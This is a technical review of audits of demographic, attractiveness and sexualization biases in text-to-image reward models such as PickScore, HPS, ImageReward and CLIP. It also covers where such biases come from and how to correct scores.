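The last row follows a criterion in *MMDT* (2025), a benchmark that penalizes models for sacrificing historical accuracy to increase diversity. It uses historical groups whose members were all of one race or gender.

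A scorer that favours one group can also rank images wrongly when the prompt names another. In the notation used for the cubes and spheres, it ranks the images correctly whichever group the prompt names only if the matching bonus $t$ is larger than the head start $|b|$. An auditor should therefore test prompts that name groups as well as neutral ones.

Some audits use real population figures as the standard instead. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham et al., 2026) compares the people drawn by three generators with public demographic data. This standard suits a generator, whose output has proportions, but it doesn't determine how to score a single image. Suppose 80% of nurses are women and a generator draws them in that proportion. If a scorer always ranks female nurses first, best-of-4 selection will return a woman unless all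 four candidates are men, so the share of women rises to $1 - 0.2^4 = 99.8\%$. If the scorer gave male and female nurses equal scores, the share would stay at 80%.

A third standard is what people choose. None of the audits below asked people to choose between matched images, so their results concern purpose bias rather than prediction bias.

### The matched images and the two analyses

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP on three sets of synthetic images. CausalFace contains portraits, SocialCounterfactuals shows people at work, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and surroundings.

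*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) studies CLIP using CausalFace and describes how the dataset was built. Its makers started from 100 random faces and turned each into six people, a man and a woman who are Asian, Black or White, all looking as alike as possible. They then varied age, smile, lighting and pose to produce 30 images of each person, or 18,000 in total. Nine raters scored each attribute in each image to check that the changes had worked.

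Abdel Magid and colleagues scored the images under prompts such as "A photo of a dishonest person" and "A photo of a nurse". The adjectives came mostly from psychological research on how people judge strangers. For each scorer, image set and prompt, they fitted the regression

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{race} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{gender} + \beta_3 \cdot (\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \varepsilon$$

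to standardized scores. The interaction term $\beta_3$ allows the gender gap to differ between races. Suppose that the average scores under "a photo of a nurse" are −0.2 for White men, 0.4 for White women, −0.3 for Black men and 0.1 for Black women (invented numbers). With White men as the baseline, $\beta_1$ is −0.1 and $\beta_2$ is 0.6. Adding these effects predicts 0.3 for Black women, so $\beta_3$ is −0.2. The gender gap is 0.6 among White people and 0.4 among Black people. With this coding, $\beta_2$ alone is not the average gender gap, which is 0.5.

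The equation has no term for the matched set to remove differences between individual faces. Hausladen and colleagues found that in CLIP these differences are larger than those between groups. Leaving them in makes the estimates less certain, while treating several versions of one face as independent makes the estimates look too certain. Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested many prompts at the 5% level, so a pattern that recurs across image sets deserves more weight than any single coefficient.

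The second analysis ranks the images within each matched set by score and averages the ranks for each race. If scores didn't differ by race, each of the three races would average 2. The average rank measures how consistently one race scores above another, but not by how much. A race that scored highest in every set would average 1 even if it led by only a hundredth of a standard deviation.

### Racial rankings and the tone of the prompt

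HPS and ImageReward scored images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, with White men above White women. The order was the same for negative prompts such as "dishonest", so the scorers appear to favor images of White people whatever the prompt, rather than just associating White people with good qualities.

VQAScore behaved differently. It ranked White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. Two numbers separate these patterns. Let $D_+$ be the average score for White people minus the average for Black people under positive prompts, and $D_-$ the same difference under negative prompts. Then

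$$\text{general lean} = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}, \qquad \text{association} = \frac{D_+ - D_-}{2}$$

HPS and ImageReward have a general bias that can affect any prompt. VQAScore's bias links race to the tone of the words, so the score differences for positive and negative wording can cancel out in an average, and a test with only neutral prompts could miss the bias.

CLIP generally ranked Black people last. Hausladen and colleagues found a related gap under neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", where Asian women had higher cosine similarities than all other groups and Black men had lower ones. They subtracted this gap to isolate the effect of each adjective. Someone auditing a scorer should report the gap too, because it affects the choice between images whenever the prompt names no group.

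### Occupations: a preference or a frequency?

Prompts about occupations produced the largest gender gaps, especially on CausalFace. On average across the scorers, they made up 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the greatest difference between men and women, though the significance of this number depends on how many of all the prompts were about occupations. The gaps followed US employment statistics, with men scoring higher in mostly male occupations and women in mostly female ones.

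The gaps were smaller on SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and backgrounds also indicate the job. A CausalFace portrait shows only a face, so its score for "a photo of a nurse" depends mostly on that face. Most generated pictures of nurses include uniforms or backgrounds, so the smaller gaps are the better guide to practice. Words such as "meek", "poor", "thug" and "seductive" were prominent among the SocialCounterfactuals prompts with large gaps.

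Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that reward models favour images that conform to the dominant group in each occupation. A scorer could produce the same pattern without any preference, simply by learning which pictures and captions occur together. In the formula that Li, Fan and colleagues give for an ideal contrastive score, let $w_o$ be the share of women among training pictures captioned with occupation $o$, and $\bar w$ their share among all pictures of people. Leaving aside the term that depends only on the image, the score for a woman minus the score for a man is

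$$\ln\frac{w_o}{1 - w_o} - \ln\frac{\bar w}{1 - \bar w}$$

If women appear in 80% of the pictures captioned "nurse" and in half of all pictures, the gap is $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ in favour of women. CLIP could therefore follow occupational statistics because its training rewarded doing so, and scorers built on CLIP could inherit the pattern.

The scorers rated men higher even in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but did not rate women higher in mostly male ones. This could reflect either a general lean towards men or the formula itself. If women appear in 65% of all pictures of people, for instance because of fashion photography, the formula will favour men for an occupation whose pictures show 60% women. Measuring the gap for the prompt "a photo of a person" would help to identify a general lean, and comparing CLIP's gaps with those of HPS would show what preference training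 added.

The gaps are a fault under the equal-score standard, whatever their cause. A picture of a male nurse satisfies a prompt for a nurse, so it should get the same score as a comparable picture of a female nurse.

### Differences besides race and gender

Matched images are not strict counterfactuals, because they can differ in overall appearance as well as in details such as earrings. Hausladen and colleagues found small differences in brightness between the groups in CausalFace. Lighting changed CLIP's social judgments of a face as much as age did, and smiling changed them more. A generator might also draw one group as more attractive, which several preference scorers would reward. An auditor can measure brightness, have people rate attractiveness, and add both to the regression.

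A flaw in one image set is unlikely to explain rankings that recur in all three, but all three sets are synthetic. This is somewhat less of a concern for CLIP, because Hausladen and colleagues found that its results on CausalFace were similar to those on two collections of real photographs across six summary measures. There is no such check for the preference scorers.

In a separate audit, *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a different racial ranking. They used the image generator FLUX to draw people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday things, such as baking, with 100 images per prompt. They scored the images under prompts that described the subject only as "a person" to compare ethnic groups, and under prompts that specified the ethnicity but not the gender to compare men and women.

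They reported the ethnic results as shares, calculated by applying a softmax to the groups' average standardized scores. The last column shows the approximate gap between two groups in standard deviations, which is the logarithm of the ratio between their shares.

| Scorer | Men minus women | Highest group | Lowest group | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | White | Indian | 0.35 |
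| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | Middle Eastern | White | 0.55 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | Latino | Black | 0.49 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | East Asian | Indian | 0.52 |

HPSv2.0 strongly favours men. Its gap of 0.60 means the man's picture wins 66% of the time, if the two pictures' scores are independent and normally distributed. HPSv2.1 slightly favours women, so an audit of HPS needs to say which version it tested. The averages for HPSv2.1 and PickScore also hide differences between racial groups. For example, PickScore favours women by 0.35 among Latino people but men by 0.15 among Indian people.

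The HPS version does not explain the conflict over race, because White people rank last of seven groups under HPSv2.0 and sixth under HPSv2.1. The images may explain it, because Cai and colleagues did not match theirs, so FLUX could have given each group different kitchens, clothes and lighting. Abdel Magid and colleagues controlled those things better, but used different prompts and fewer everyday scenes. Scoring both collections with the same version of HPS and the same prompts would show which difference matters. Until then, the claim that HPS favours White people applies to the matched sets and not to generated images in general.

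#### Why skin lightness gives a different answer

Xu found little preference for lighter or darker skin on real faces. This can be consistent with the racial rankings, because a face edited to be lighter or darker would usually look like the same person in different light rather than someone of another race. A scorer's ratings could be unaffected by that edit and still depend on the combination of features by which people recognize race.

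Xu therefore says that his results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. Abdel Magid and colleagues had considered classifying generated people by skin tone but decided against it, because lighting changed the measurements too much and skin tone leaves out features such as hair texture.

When Xu compared synthetic and real faces, his largest effect disappeared on the photographs, so the racial rankings may not hold on photographs either. The Chicago Face Database, a collection of portraits with self-reported race and gender, would be a good dataset for repeating the ranking test.

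### MJ-Bench and the problem with rewarding equal scores

Chen and colleagues had already tested scorers for demographic bias in 2024, as part of MJ-Bench. They covered 80 occupations and 60 fields of study. For each occupation, they used image editing to produce 1,080 variations, combining three age groups, six races, three genders, five nationalities and four religions. They expected an unbiased scorer to rate every variation equally.

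Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the two versions' scores differ by less than a fixed threshold. The table also shows the same scorers' accuracy on MJ-Bench's alignment pairs, where one image fits the prompt better and a near-tie counts as an error.

| Scorer | Bias pairs with near-equal scores | Accuracy on alignment pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 31.0% | 58.8% |
| ImageReward | 40.9% | 50.9% |
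| HPSv2.1 | 55.0% | 47.3% |
| CLIP | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 61.4% | 32.4% |
| BLIP | 68.7% | 17.3% |

The fairness and alignment columns rank the six scorers in exactly opposite orders, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. This is probably because both measures depend on how widely a scorer spreads its scores. A scorer that gave every image the same score would get 100% for fairness and 0% for alignment. PickScore's low fairness figure is therefore weak evidence that it is the most biased of the six, and the measure doesn't show which groups any of them favour.

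Two other measures have a different flaw because Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1, then divided their spread by their average, which can be close to zero. Using the signed difference between paired scores, in units of each scorer's standard deviation, would avoid both problems.

The later benchmarks with a fairness category don't repeat this test. In *MJ-VIDEO*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended MJ-Bench to video and asked annotators whether each video was free of bias. These labels test whether a judge can recognize a biased video, not whether it scores groups equally. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) also has a bias category, but it tests vision-language models that choose between two responses. For image scorers, the audits by Cai and colleagues and by Abdel Magid and colleagues come closest to being successors.

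### Sexualized content

MJ-Bench's safety category includes 472 pairs in which one image contains nudity or other sexual content and the other is a copy with that area painted over, for instance with clothing. With near-ties excluded, PickScore gave the safe image the higher score in 42.2% of safety pairs, HPSv2.1 in 41.3%, ImageReward in 38.7% and LAION-Aesthetics in 53.6%. These averages also cover a smaller number of pairs about crime and other disturbing subjects.

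The figures don't show that the scorers reward nudity. A language model wrote the captions, and for 177 pairs Chen and colleagues told it to use indirect wording to steer judges towards the sexual image. The painted clothing may also look worse than the original. A fairer test would use captions that mention neither clothing nor nudity, and include placebo edits that replace clothes with other clothes. It would then compare the effect of removing clothing for women and for men.

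Abdel Magid and colleagues break down their evidence by gender, but it comes from optimization. They used ReNO, the noise-adjustment method from the test with unattractive faces, on three generators. Their prompts asked for full-body photos of men and women of six ethnic groups, often doing something ordinary like holding a book. One program classified each image as sexual or not, and another measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, not counting facial skin as bare.

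PickScore caused the largest increase on both measures. The rate of sexualized images rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Abdel Magid and colleagues print these figures as percentages, but they are differences between the rates before and after optimization. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The skin measure is a useful check because a classifier of sexual content may flag women more readily than men in similar clothes.

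#### A control that needs no training data

Some of the increase could come from the generator. Its images might drift towards nudity whenever anything disturbs the noise. To check, Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the same optimization with a formula in place of a scorer. The formula divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as the JPEG format does, and measures how much fine detail each block contains. It has learned nothing from pictures of people or from anyone's preferences. The increase that PickScore itself causes is its total minus the control's:

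$$\Delta_{\text{PickScore}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}$$

calculated separately for women and men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the control inconsistently, however. According to the main text, it maximizes fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards images with less of it. Bare skin is often smoother than clothing, so a control that rewards smoothness could itself increase bare skin, and subtracting its effect would hide part of PickScore's. A control that rewards detail could reduce bare skin, which would exaggerate PickScore's effect. Running both versions would show how much the direction matters, though neither would be completely neutral.

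### When optimization changes the person's race

In another experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for starting noise that produced a specific kind of person, such as a Black female doctor, from a prompt that asked only for a doctor. They then optimized the image under that neutral prompt and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. On average, 89.2% of the non-White people became White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People who started out White nearly always stayed White. Optimizing with ImageReward also turned more than 39% of women into men.

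The generator might again be responsible, because producing some of these people required special noise, and any disturbance could return the image to the generator's usual output. To check this, Abdel Magid and colleagues also lowered the score. Non-White people then mostly kept their apparent race, and with HPS and ImageReward more people became Black. A return to the generator's usual output should not depend so strongly on whether the score is raised or lowered, so the scorers probably contributed.

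The race classification method is a weaker point. The researchers averaged the CLIP embeddings of Chicago Face Database portraits for each combination of race and gender, then assigned each generated image to the group with the closest average. HPS is also based on CLIP, so optimization could move an image towards the "White" average in ways that a human viewer would not notice. But this can't be the whole explanation. ImageReward uses BLIP and still produced 76.1%, while CLIP, the scorer most like the classifier, had the lowest of the three rates. Human judgments of a sample of images before and after optimization would show how many of the changes are visible.

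Cai and colleagues offer a partial check on gender, using three vision-language models instead of CLIP to classify people. They trained a video generator with different scorers, using prompts that did not specify gender. Men made up about 90% of the people before training, 96% after training with HPSv2.0, 69% with PickScore and 61% with HPSv2.1. The direction of each change matches the gender gaps in the scores. Their ethnicity results for the same videos are unusable because some published values are below the minimum their formula allows.

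## Tracing a bias to its source

HPSv2.0 strongly favours pictures of men and HPSv2.1 slightly favours pictures of women, although both started from the same backbone, CLIP. The difference probably comes from the training data, which reflect the people who chose between images, the instructions they followed and the pool of images they chose from. A bias can start in any of these three or in the backbone. Abdel Magid and colleagues add the model's design and training procedure as possible sources, which an auditor has to hold constant while testing the other four.

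| Possible source | Comparison | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | score the same pairs with the untuned model | the same lean at a similar size | no lean, or the opposite one |
| Annotators | inspect the raw choices, then have other people judge the same images under the same instructions | the lean differs between the groups | the raw choices show no lean, or both groups lean equally |
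| Instructions | give similar people different instructions for the same images | the lean changes with the wording | the lean stays the same |
| Image pool | give the same people matched images that differ only in the feature | the lean disappears | the lean remains |

If two groups of annotators show a bias equally, it is not specific to either group, but it may still be a preference they share.

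### What the untuned backbone can settle

The first comparison needs no new human judgments. The auditor scores the same counterfactual pairs with both models and calculates

$$D = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{tuned}}}{\sigma_{\text{tuned}}} - \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{backbone}}}{\sigma_{\text{backbone}}}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average paired score difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that model's scores on comparable images. If the tuned scorer has a bias and $D$ is near zero, the backbone probably supplied it. CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 are all at chance on the position of objects, for example. But CLIP doesn't share the preference scorers' lean towards attractive faces, and both CLIP and BLIP beat the tuned scorers on anti-aesthetic prompts, so tuning matters in those cases.

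The gender gaps that Cai and colleagues measured show why the subtraction is useful. For HPSv2.0, $D$ is 0.68 towards men, slightly more than the model's own lean, because CLIP leans the other way. For PickScore, $D$ is 0.04 towards women, so more than half of the model's small lean was already in CLIP.

The baseline has to be the exact model the developers started from. HPSv2 started from an OpenCLIP model. Cai and colleagues describe their CLIP baseline as the scorers' shared starting point but cite OpenAI's original CLIP. If they used OpenAI's model, part of $D$ reflects differences between two versions of CLIP.

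A backbone can also contribute to a bias that it doesn't show itself. If it represents slim faces and well-lit portraits in similar ways, training that rewards good lighting may raise the scores of slim faces too. When Wu and colleagues froze HPSv2's whole text network during training, the scorer still predicted 82.9% of human choices, compared with 83.3% for the final version. With the image network frozen, it predicted 78.4%. These results suggest that preference training depends mostly on changing how the model represents images, so a weakness in reading prompts could easily survive it.

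### Who chose the images, and under what instructions

The three main preference datasets differ in almost every respect.

| | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | ImageRewardDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
| Annotators | 4,375 users in the training set | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers | staff hired through an annotation company |
| Prompts | written by the annotators | users' prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, and photo captions | other users' prompts |
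| Instructions | choose the image you personally prefer | rank by aesthetic appeal, considering alignment and quality | rank by alignment, fidelity and harmlessness |
| If quality and alignment conflict | no stated rule | quality first | quality usually first |
| Images | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2 and real photographs | images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion output |

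Kirstain and colleagues recruited Pick-a-Pic's users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. These users knew what they meant by their prompts, whereas hired annotators have to guess. When friends and colleagues of the researchers judged the same images, they matched the users' choices with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. An auditor could check whether the two groups' disagreements lean towards a feature such as attractiveness, since the accuracy figure alone doesn't reveal a bias in either group.

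Of HPDv2's 57 contractors, 37 were aged 25–35 and 13 were aged 18–25, and none had special training in art. A single annotator ranked each group of four training images, an average of about 2,150 groups per annotator. Wu and colleagues did not record who ranked which group, so nobody can test whether a few people produced a particular bias. Pick-a-Pic has anonymous user IDs, which make that test possible.

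For ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues tested applicants and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. This removes careless workers but also people with unusual taste. Of those they hired, 95.8% had at least a college-level education. Annotators for both ImageRewardDB and HPDv2 worked with machine translations of the prompts. A bad translation makes it harder to judge whether an image is faithful to its prompt, so the annotators' choices may reflect faithfulness less than the researchers intended.

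#### How far the instructions differ

HPDv2's instructions to annotators put image quality first. If one image is more appealing and better made, or the other is badly distorted and blurred, the better-looking image should win even if it matches the prompt less well. Alignment with the prompt decides only when the images are about equally appealing. For example, when the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, the instructions rank a well-made cat with elf ears above a blurred, malformed cat with horns. A scorer could therefore learn to put appeal before faithfulness to the prompt from annotators who followed the instructions correctly.

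Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward responds less to attractive faces because its annotation instructions put the least weight on personal or aesthetic preference. But the instructions also rank fidelity and harmlessness above alignment in most cases, except when an image matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse otherwise. Beauty still counts toward fidelity, since the highest fidelity grade is for "beautiful and coordinated pictures" without errors. ImageReward's annotators also rated every image before ranking it, and its backbone, annotators and images all differed from those of the other scorers.

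Mannering and colleagues' own experiment with two wordings is better evidence that instructions matter, because the fidelity wording reduced the bias without removing it.

Annotators' instructions can sometimes be ruled out as the source of a bias because they favor the opposite result. HPDv2's annotators had a rule against badly blurred images, yet Xu, who ran the skin-lightness audit, found that HPSv2 gives blurred faces higher scores, which the rule can't easily explain. Scoring the blurred faces with HPSv2's exact OpenCLIP backbone would show whether the preference existed before tuning.

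### What the raw choices show

Many of the chosen images in a dataset can share a feature because it is common among all the images being compared. To measure preference for the feature, an auditor needs pairs in which only one image has it. If that image is chosen in about half of these pairs, the choices show no overall preference for the feature.

Cai and colleagues analysed gender this way. They used a language model to label the captions and three vision-language models to label the images, then kept pairs showing one of 42 activities. In HPDv2, people more often chose the man for 18 of the 26 activities with enough mixed pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, they more often chose the woman for 11 of 18. If each activity were a coin toss, a result at least as lopsided in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time for HPDv2 and 24% for Pick-a-Pic. So HPDv2 provides moderate evidence of a preference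 for men, while Pick-a-Pic's apparent preference for women could easily be chance. The number of mixed pairs in which people chose each gender would be more informative, because counting activities gives rare ones the same weight as common ones.

For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues report that White people account for 43.3% of the preferences in HPDv2 and 40.1% in Pick-a-Pic, and suggest that human preferences may favour western looks. If these figures are shares of the chosen images, they say more about the pool. Each pair has two images and one winner, so

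$$\text{share among winners} \le 2 \times \text{share in the pool}$$

In a pool with equal numbers from the seven ethnic groups, each group would supply 14.3% of the images, so White people could make up at most 28.6% of the winners, and only if they won every time. To reach 43.3% of the winners, they must have made up at least 21.7% of HPDv2's pool. If they made up 43.3% of the pool, they would make up the same share of the winners without any racial preference. HPSv2.0 also ranks White people lower relative to other groups than CLIP does, which fits a skewed pool better than a strong preference for White people.

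Mixed pairs can still mislead if one generator draws better pictures and also draws the feature more often. An auditor can adjust for this with

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(f_A - f_B) + \gamma_{g(A)} - \gamma_{g(B)}$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the probabilities that people choose each image, $f$ is 1 if an image has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_g$ is the overall strength of generator $g$. If $\beta$ falls to zero once the generator terms are included, the pool explains the apparent preference. The adjustment is essential for HPDv2, where the two images in a pair always come from different sources.

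#### Sexualized images in Pick-a-Pic

An audit of Pick-a-Pic has the same difficulty with the pool. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced Concept2Concept, which runs an object detector over a set of images and counts which concepts occur together. They drew ten random samples of 1,000 examples from the training data and, for each example, kept the image the user had chosen, or a random one if there was a tie. "Woman" often occurred together with nudity and lingerie, including in images whose prompts asked for neither. The prompt "Japanese redhead woman", for instance, produced a naked figure. They also found child sexual abuse material and reported it to the dataset's makers, who took the dataset offline.

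These findings cover only the chosen images, so they show what the training data rewarded but not what users preferred. If both images in a pair were sexualized, the chosen one would be too. The app also replaced only the rejected image after each choice, so one popular image could win many pairs. Testing user preference would still require counting how often the sexualized image won in pairs where only one image was sexualized and the prompt did not ask for nudity.

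*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that generators tuned with PickScore produced more sexual or otherwise unsafe images than those tuned with HPSv2, even for harmless prompts. It attributes this to the many unsafe prompts in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. When a prompt asks for nudity, people may choose the more explicit image because it matches the prompt better, and a reward model trained on those choices could wrongly favor explicit images for other prompts. Retraining PickScore without the unsafe prompts would test this explanation.

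#### Reversing the choices

Cai and colleagues also tested directly whether choices can create a gender bias. They trained two scorers from CLIP on the same 2.94 million pairs of generated images, each pair showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The man's image always won in the first scorer's training data, while the second scorer's data always favoured the woman's. Changing only these choices reversed the bias, from 1.53 standard deviations in favour of men in the first scorer to 0.74 in favour of women in the second.

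The size of the effect is less informative. The benchmark has 100 images of men and 100 of women for each of 294 combinations of activity and ethnicity, which makes exactly 2.94 million pairs, so the scorers were probably tested on their training images. Also, no real group of annotators chooses one gender every time. The experiment shows that biased choices can produce a biased scorer, but it doesn't show that they caused the bias in HPSv2.0.

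### The origins of LAION-Aesthetics

Public records can sometimes provide information missing from a dataset. Taylor and colleagues used code, datasets, a blog post and an unlisted video by LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, to reconstruct how LAION-Aesthetics was made. The model was trained on 428,632 images from three sources.

| Dataset | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
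| AVA | 255,530 (60%) | members of an English-language photography contest site | 210.1 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 (34%) | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 (6%) | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.48 |

In the second dataset, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. Schuhmann included each dataset once and chose the linear design because the results suited his own taste. If every image counted once in training, a single rating in the second dataset had about as much influence as 175 ratings in AVA. Those 50 volunteers would then have supplied roughly 30% of the scores the model learned to predict.

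The ratings also measured different things. Contest members judged photographs against a theme, while the other raters said how much they liked an image. In AVA, photographs from contests with negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A model trained on the average scores could therefore learn to give bleak subjects lower scores, even when the photographs fit their themes well.

Taylor and colleagues present this history as a possible origin of the biases found in their audit, and the records don't support a stronger claim. They suggest, for example, that the many photographs in the training data may explain the high scores for photorealistic images. But the model learns from ratings, not from how common a type of image is, so adding photographs with low ratings would not make it favour photographs.

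The model's simple form allows a stronger test. Its score is $w \cdot v + b$, so the average gap between two groups of images, $G$ and $H$, is

$$\bar s_G - \bar s_H = w \cdot (\bar v_G - \bar v_H)$$

where $\bar v$ is a group's average CLIP embedding. An auditor can fit a separate $w$ to each of the three datasets and calculate the gap again, for instance between pictures of women and men. If only the AVA version favours women, the source lies in AVA's images or ratings. If all three versions do, the raters may share a taste, or CLIP may represent women similarly to something else that the raters liked. Refitting the model on another backbone's embeddings would help to separate those explanations. An exact reconstruction may be impossible because Schuhmann says he can no longer find some of the code.

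### An experiment that separates the sources

A difference in scores between a backbone and its tuned version shows that tuning had an effect, but not whether the annotators, their instructions or the image pool caused it, because tuning introduces all three at once. Comparing PickScore with ImageReward doesn't help much, since they differ in all three and in their backbones.

An existing model could help show whether ImageReward responds less strongly than PickScore to attractive faces because of BLIP or because of its training data. Xu and colleagues trained a CLIP-based version of ImageReward on the same preference data, and it predicted 63.0% of choices, compared with 65.1% for the BLIP version. If the CLIP version responded to attractive faces as strongly as PickScore does, the weaker response would probably come from BLIP. If it responded as weakly as the BLIP version, the data would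 be the better explanation, though this test couldn't separate the effects of the instructions, annotators and images.

To separate those three, an auditor can vary them independently. Two groups of annotators, such as app users and contractors, judge two pools of images, one from an existing dataset and one of matched pairs. Both pools use the same prompts, written by neither group. Within each group, chance decides whether a person gets the personal-preference or the fidelity instructions. This gives eight sets of choices. The auditor then trains the same backbone on each set, with the same number of pairs and the same settings, and scores one separate collection of counterfactual pairs with all eight models. The results go into

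$$\bar\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_I I + \beta_P P + \varepsilon$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is each model's standardized average score difference, and $A$, $I$ and $P$ are $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for one version of the annotators, instructions or pool and $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ for the other. A large $\beta_P$ with small values for the other two would point to the pool, for example. Extra terms can test combinations, since the instructions may influence contractors more than app users.

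Each model needs several training runs with different random seeds, so that the auditor can tell a real effect from training noise. These runs should take little compute, since PickScore trained in less than an hour on eight GPUs. Most of the expense would be in collecting human choices, but small sets may be enough. When ImageReward was trained on 1,000 prompts instead of about 8,000, its accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 63.1%.

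If all eight models show about the same bias, $\beta_0$ will be large and the other coefficients small. The auditor should then compare $\beta_0$ with the untuned backbone's score difference. If the two match, the backbone is the likely source. If they don't, the raw choices in the matched pool can show whether both groups of annotators share the preference. If the choices show no such preference, the training procedure is the most likely source.

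## Correcting a score and checking the correction

A developer who has found a bias can adjust the finished scores, average several scorers, compare scores under contrasting prompts, or retrain the model. Adjusting scores takes only a measurement of the feature causing the bias and some arithmetic, while retraining takes new image pairs and computing time. Every method also requires deciding how much the feature should affect the score. Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect it only when the prompt explicitly asks for attractiveness.

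### Subtracting the feature

To reach that target, Mannering and colleagues look for corrected scores $\hat S$ that minimize

$$L = \lVert S - \hat S \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat S)$$

where $S$ is the original score and $A$ is the attractiveness that a separate network predicts for the face. The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between $A$ and $\hat S$, which is zero when a face's attractiveness reveals nothing about its score. They set $\lambda$ to eight times the variance of the scores and allow only corrections of the form

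$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

For each of five generators, they fitted the two $\beta$ values on 1,000 images and tested them on 9,000 others. For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of scorer and generator, the highest remaining correlation was 0.11.

A correction can be worked out by hand, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2, predicted attractiveness has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and their correlation is 0.3. The slope is then $0.3 \times 2 / 0.25 = 2.4$ points per unit of predicted attractiveness. Setting $\beta_0$ to −2.4 removes the whole linear relationship, and setting $\beta_1$ to $2.4 \times 0.6 = 1.44$ keeps the average score unchanged.

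| Portrait | Original score | Attractiveness | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 0.9 | 9.5 − 2.16 + 1.44 = 8.78 |
| B | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 − 1.20 + 1.44 = 9.24 |

Portrait A goes from leading by 0.5 points to trailing by 0.46. The published loss makes a smaller correction because it also penalizes changes to the scores. It reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09, which means it removed about three quarters of the slope.

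The constant $\beta_1$ doesn't affect the ranking of one generator's images, but it does affect how generators compare on a leaderboard. Minimizing the loss sets $\beta_1$ so that the average score stays the same, and Mannering and colleagues fitted it separately for each generator. Their correction therefore leaves each generator's average almost unchanged, so a generator that draws better-looking people keeps its advantage. To remove that advantage, a developer would have to use the same $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ for every generator.

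The slope also includes the effect of anything correlated with attractiveness. If the more attractive faces also have fewer distortions, subtracting the slope will lower the scores of well-drawn faces. Estimating the slope from edited versions of the same face would reduce this problem, as long as the edits didn't change the picture's quality.

Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the correction inherits the biases of the attractiveness predictor. In an earlier example, a CelebA-based measure rated women 0.45 standard deviations higher than men. With the invented numbers above, a correction using such a predictor would lower women's scores by $0.45 \times 0.25 \times 2.4 = 0.27$ points relative to men's.

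Subtraction is also wrong when the prompt asks for the feature. A developer can have a language model check each prompt and switch the correction off where necessary. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a switch of this kind for training generators. If a feature is unwanted for the prompt and a detector finds it in the image, the preference reward $z$ becomes

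$$\bar z = z - \max(z, 0)$$

This rule cancels a positive reward and leaves a negative one alone. Avoiding the feature adds no reward, so training doesn't push the generator to overcorrect. The rule is less suitable for best-of-n selection, because an image whose reward was cancelled still ranks above every image with a negative reward. The prompt check will also make mistakes. In a related check in the same system, which identifies prompts that demand strict adherence, the classifier agreed with human labels on 89.5% of 400 prompts.

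Switching the correction off doesn't help someone who asks for an unattractive face, because the original preference for attractive faces returns.

### Averaging scorers with opposite biases

If one scorer favours vivid colours and another favours muted ones, their average may favour neither. Yuan and colleagues tested this idea in their inpainting study by using the average rank across nine scorers to pick the best and worst candidates for training. Ranks can be averaged even though the scorers use different scales.

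The table shows GPT-4's overall ratings of the generators after they were trained on the chosen pairs. In a separate check, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 86% of image pairs.

| Generator | Before training | HPSv2 | PickScore | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 83.9 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 84.6 |

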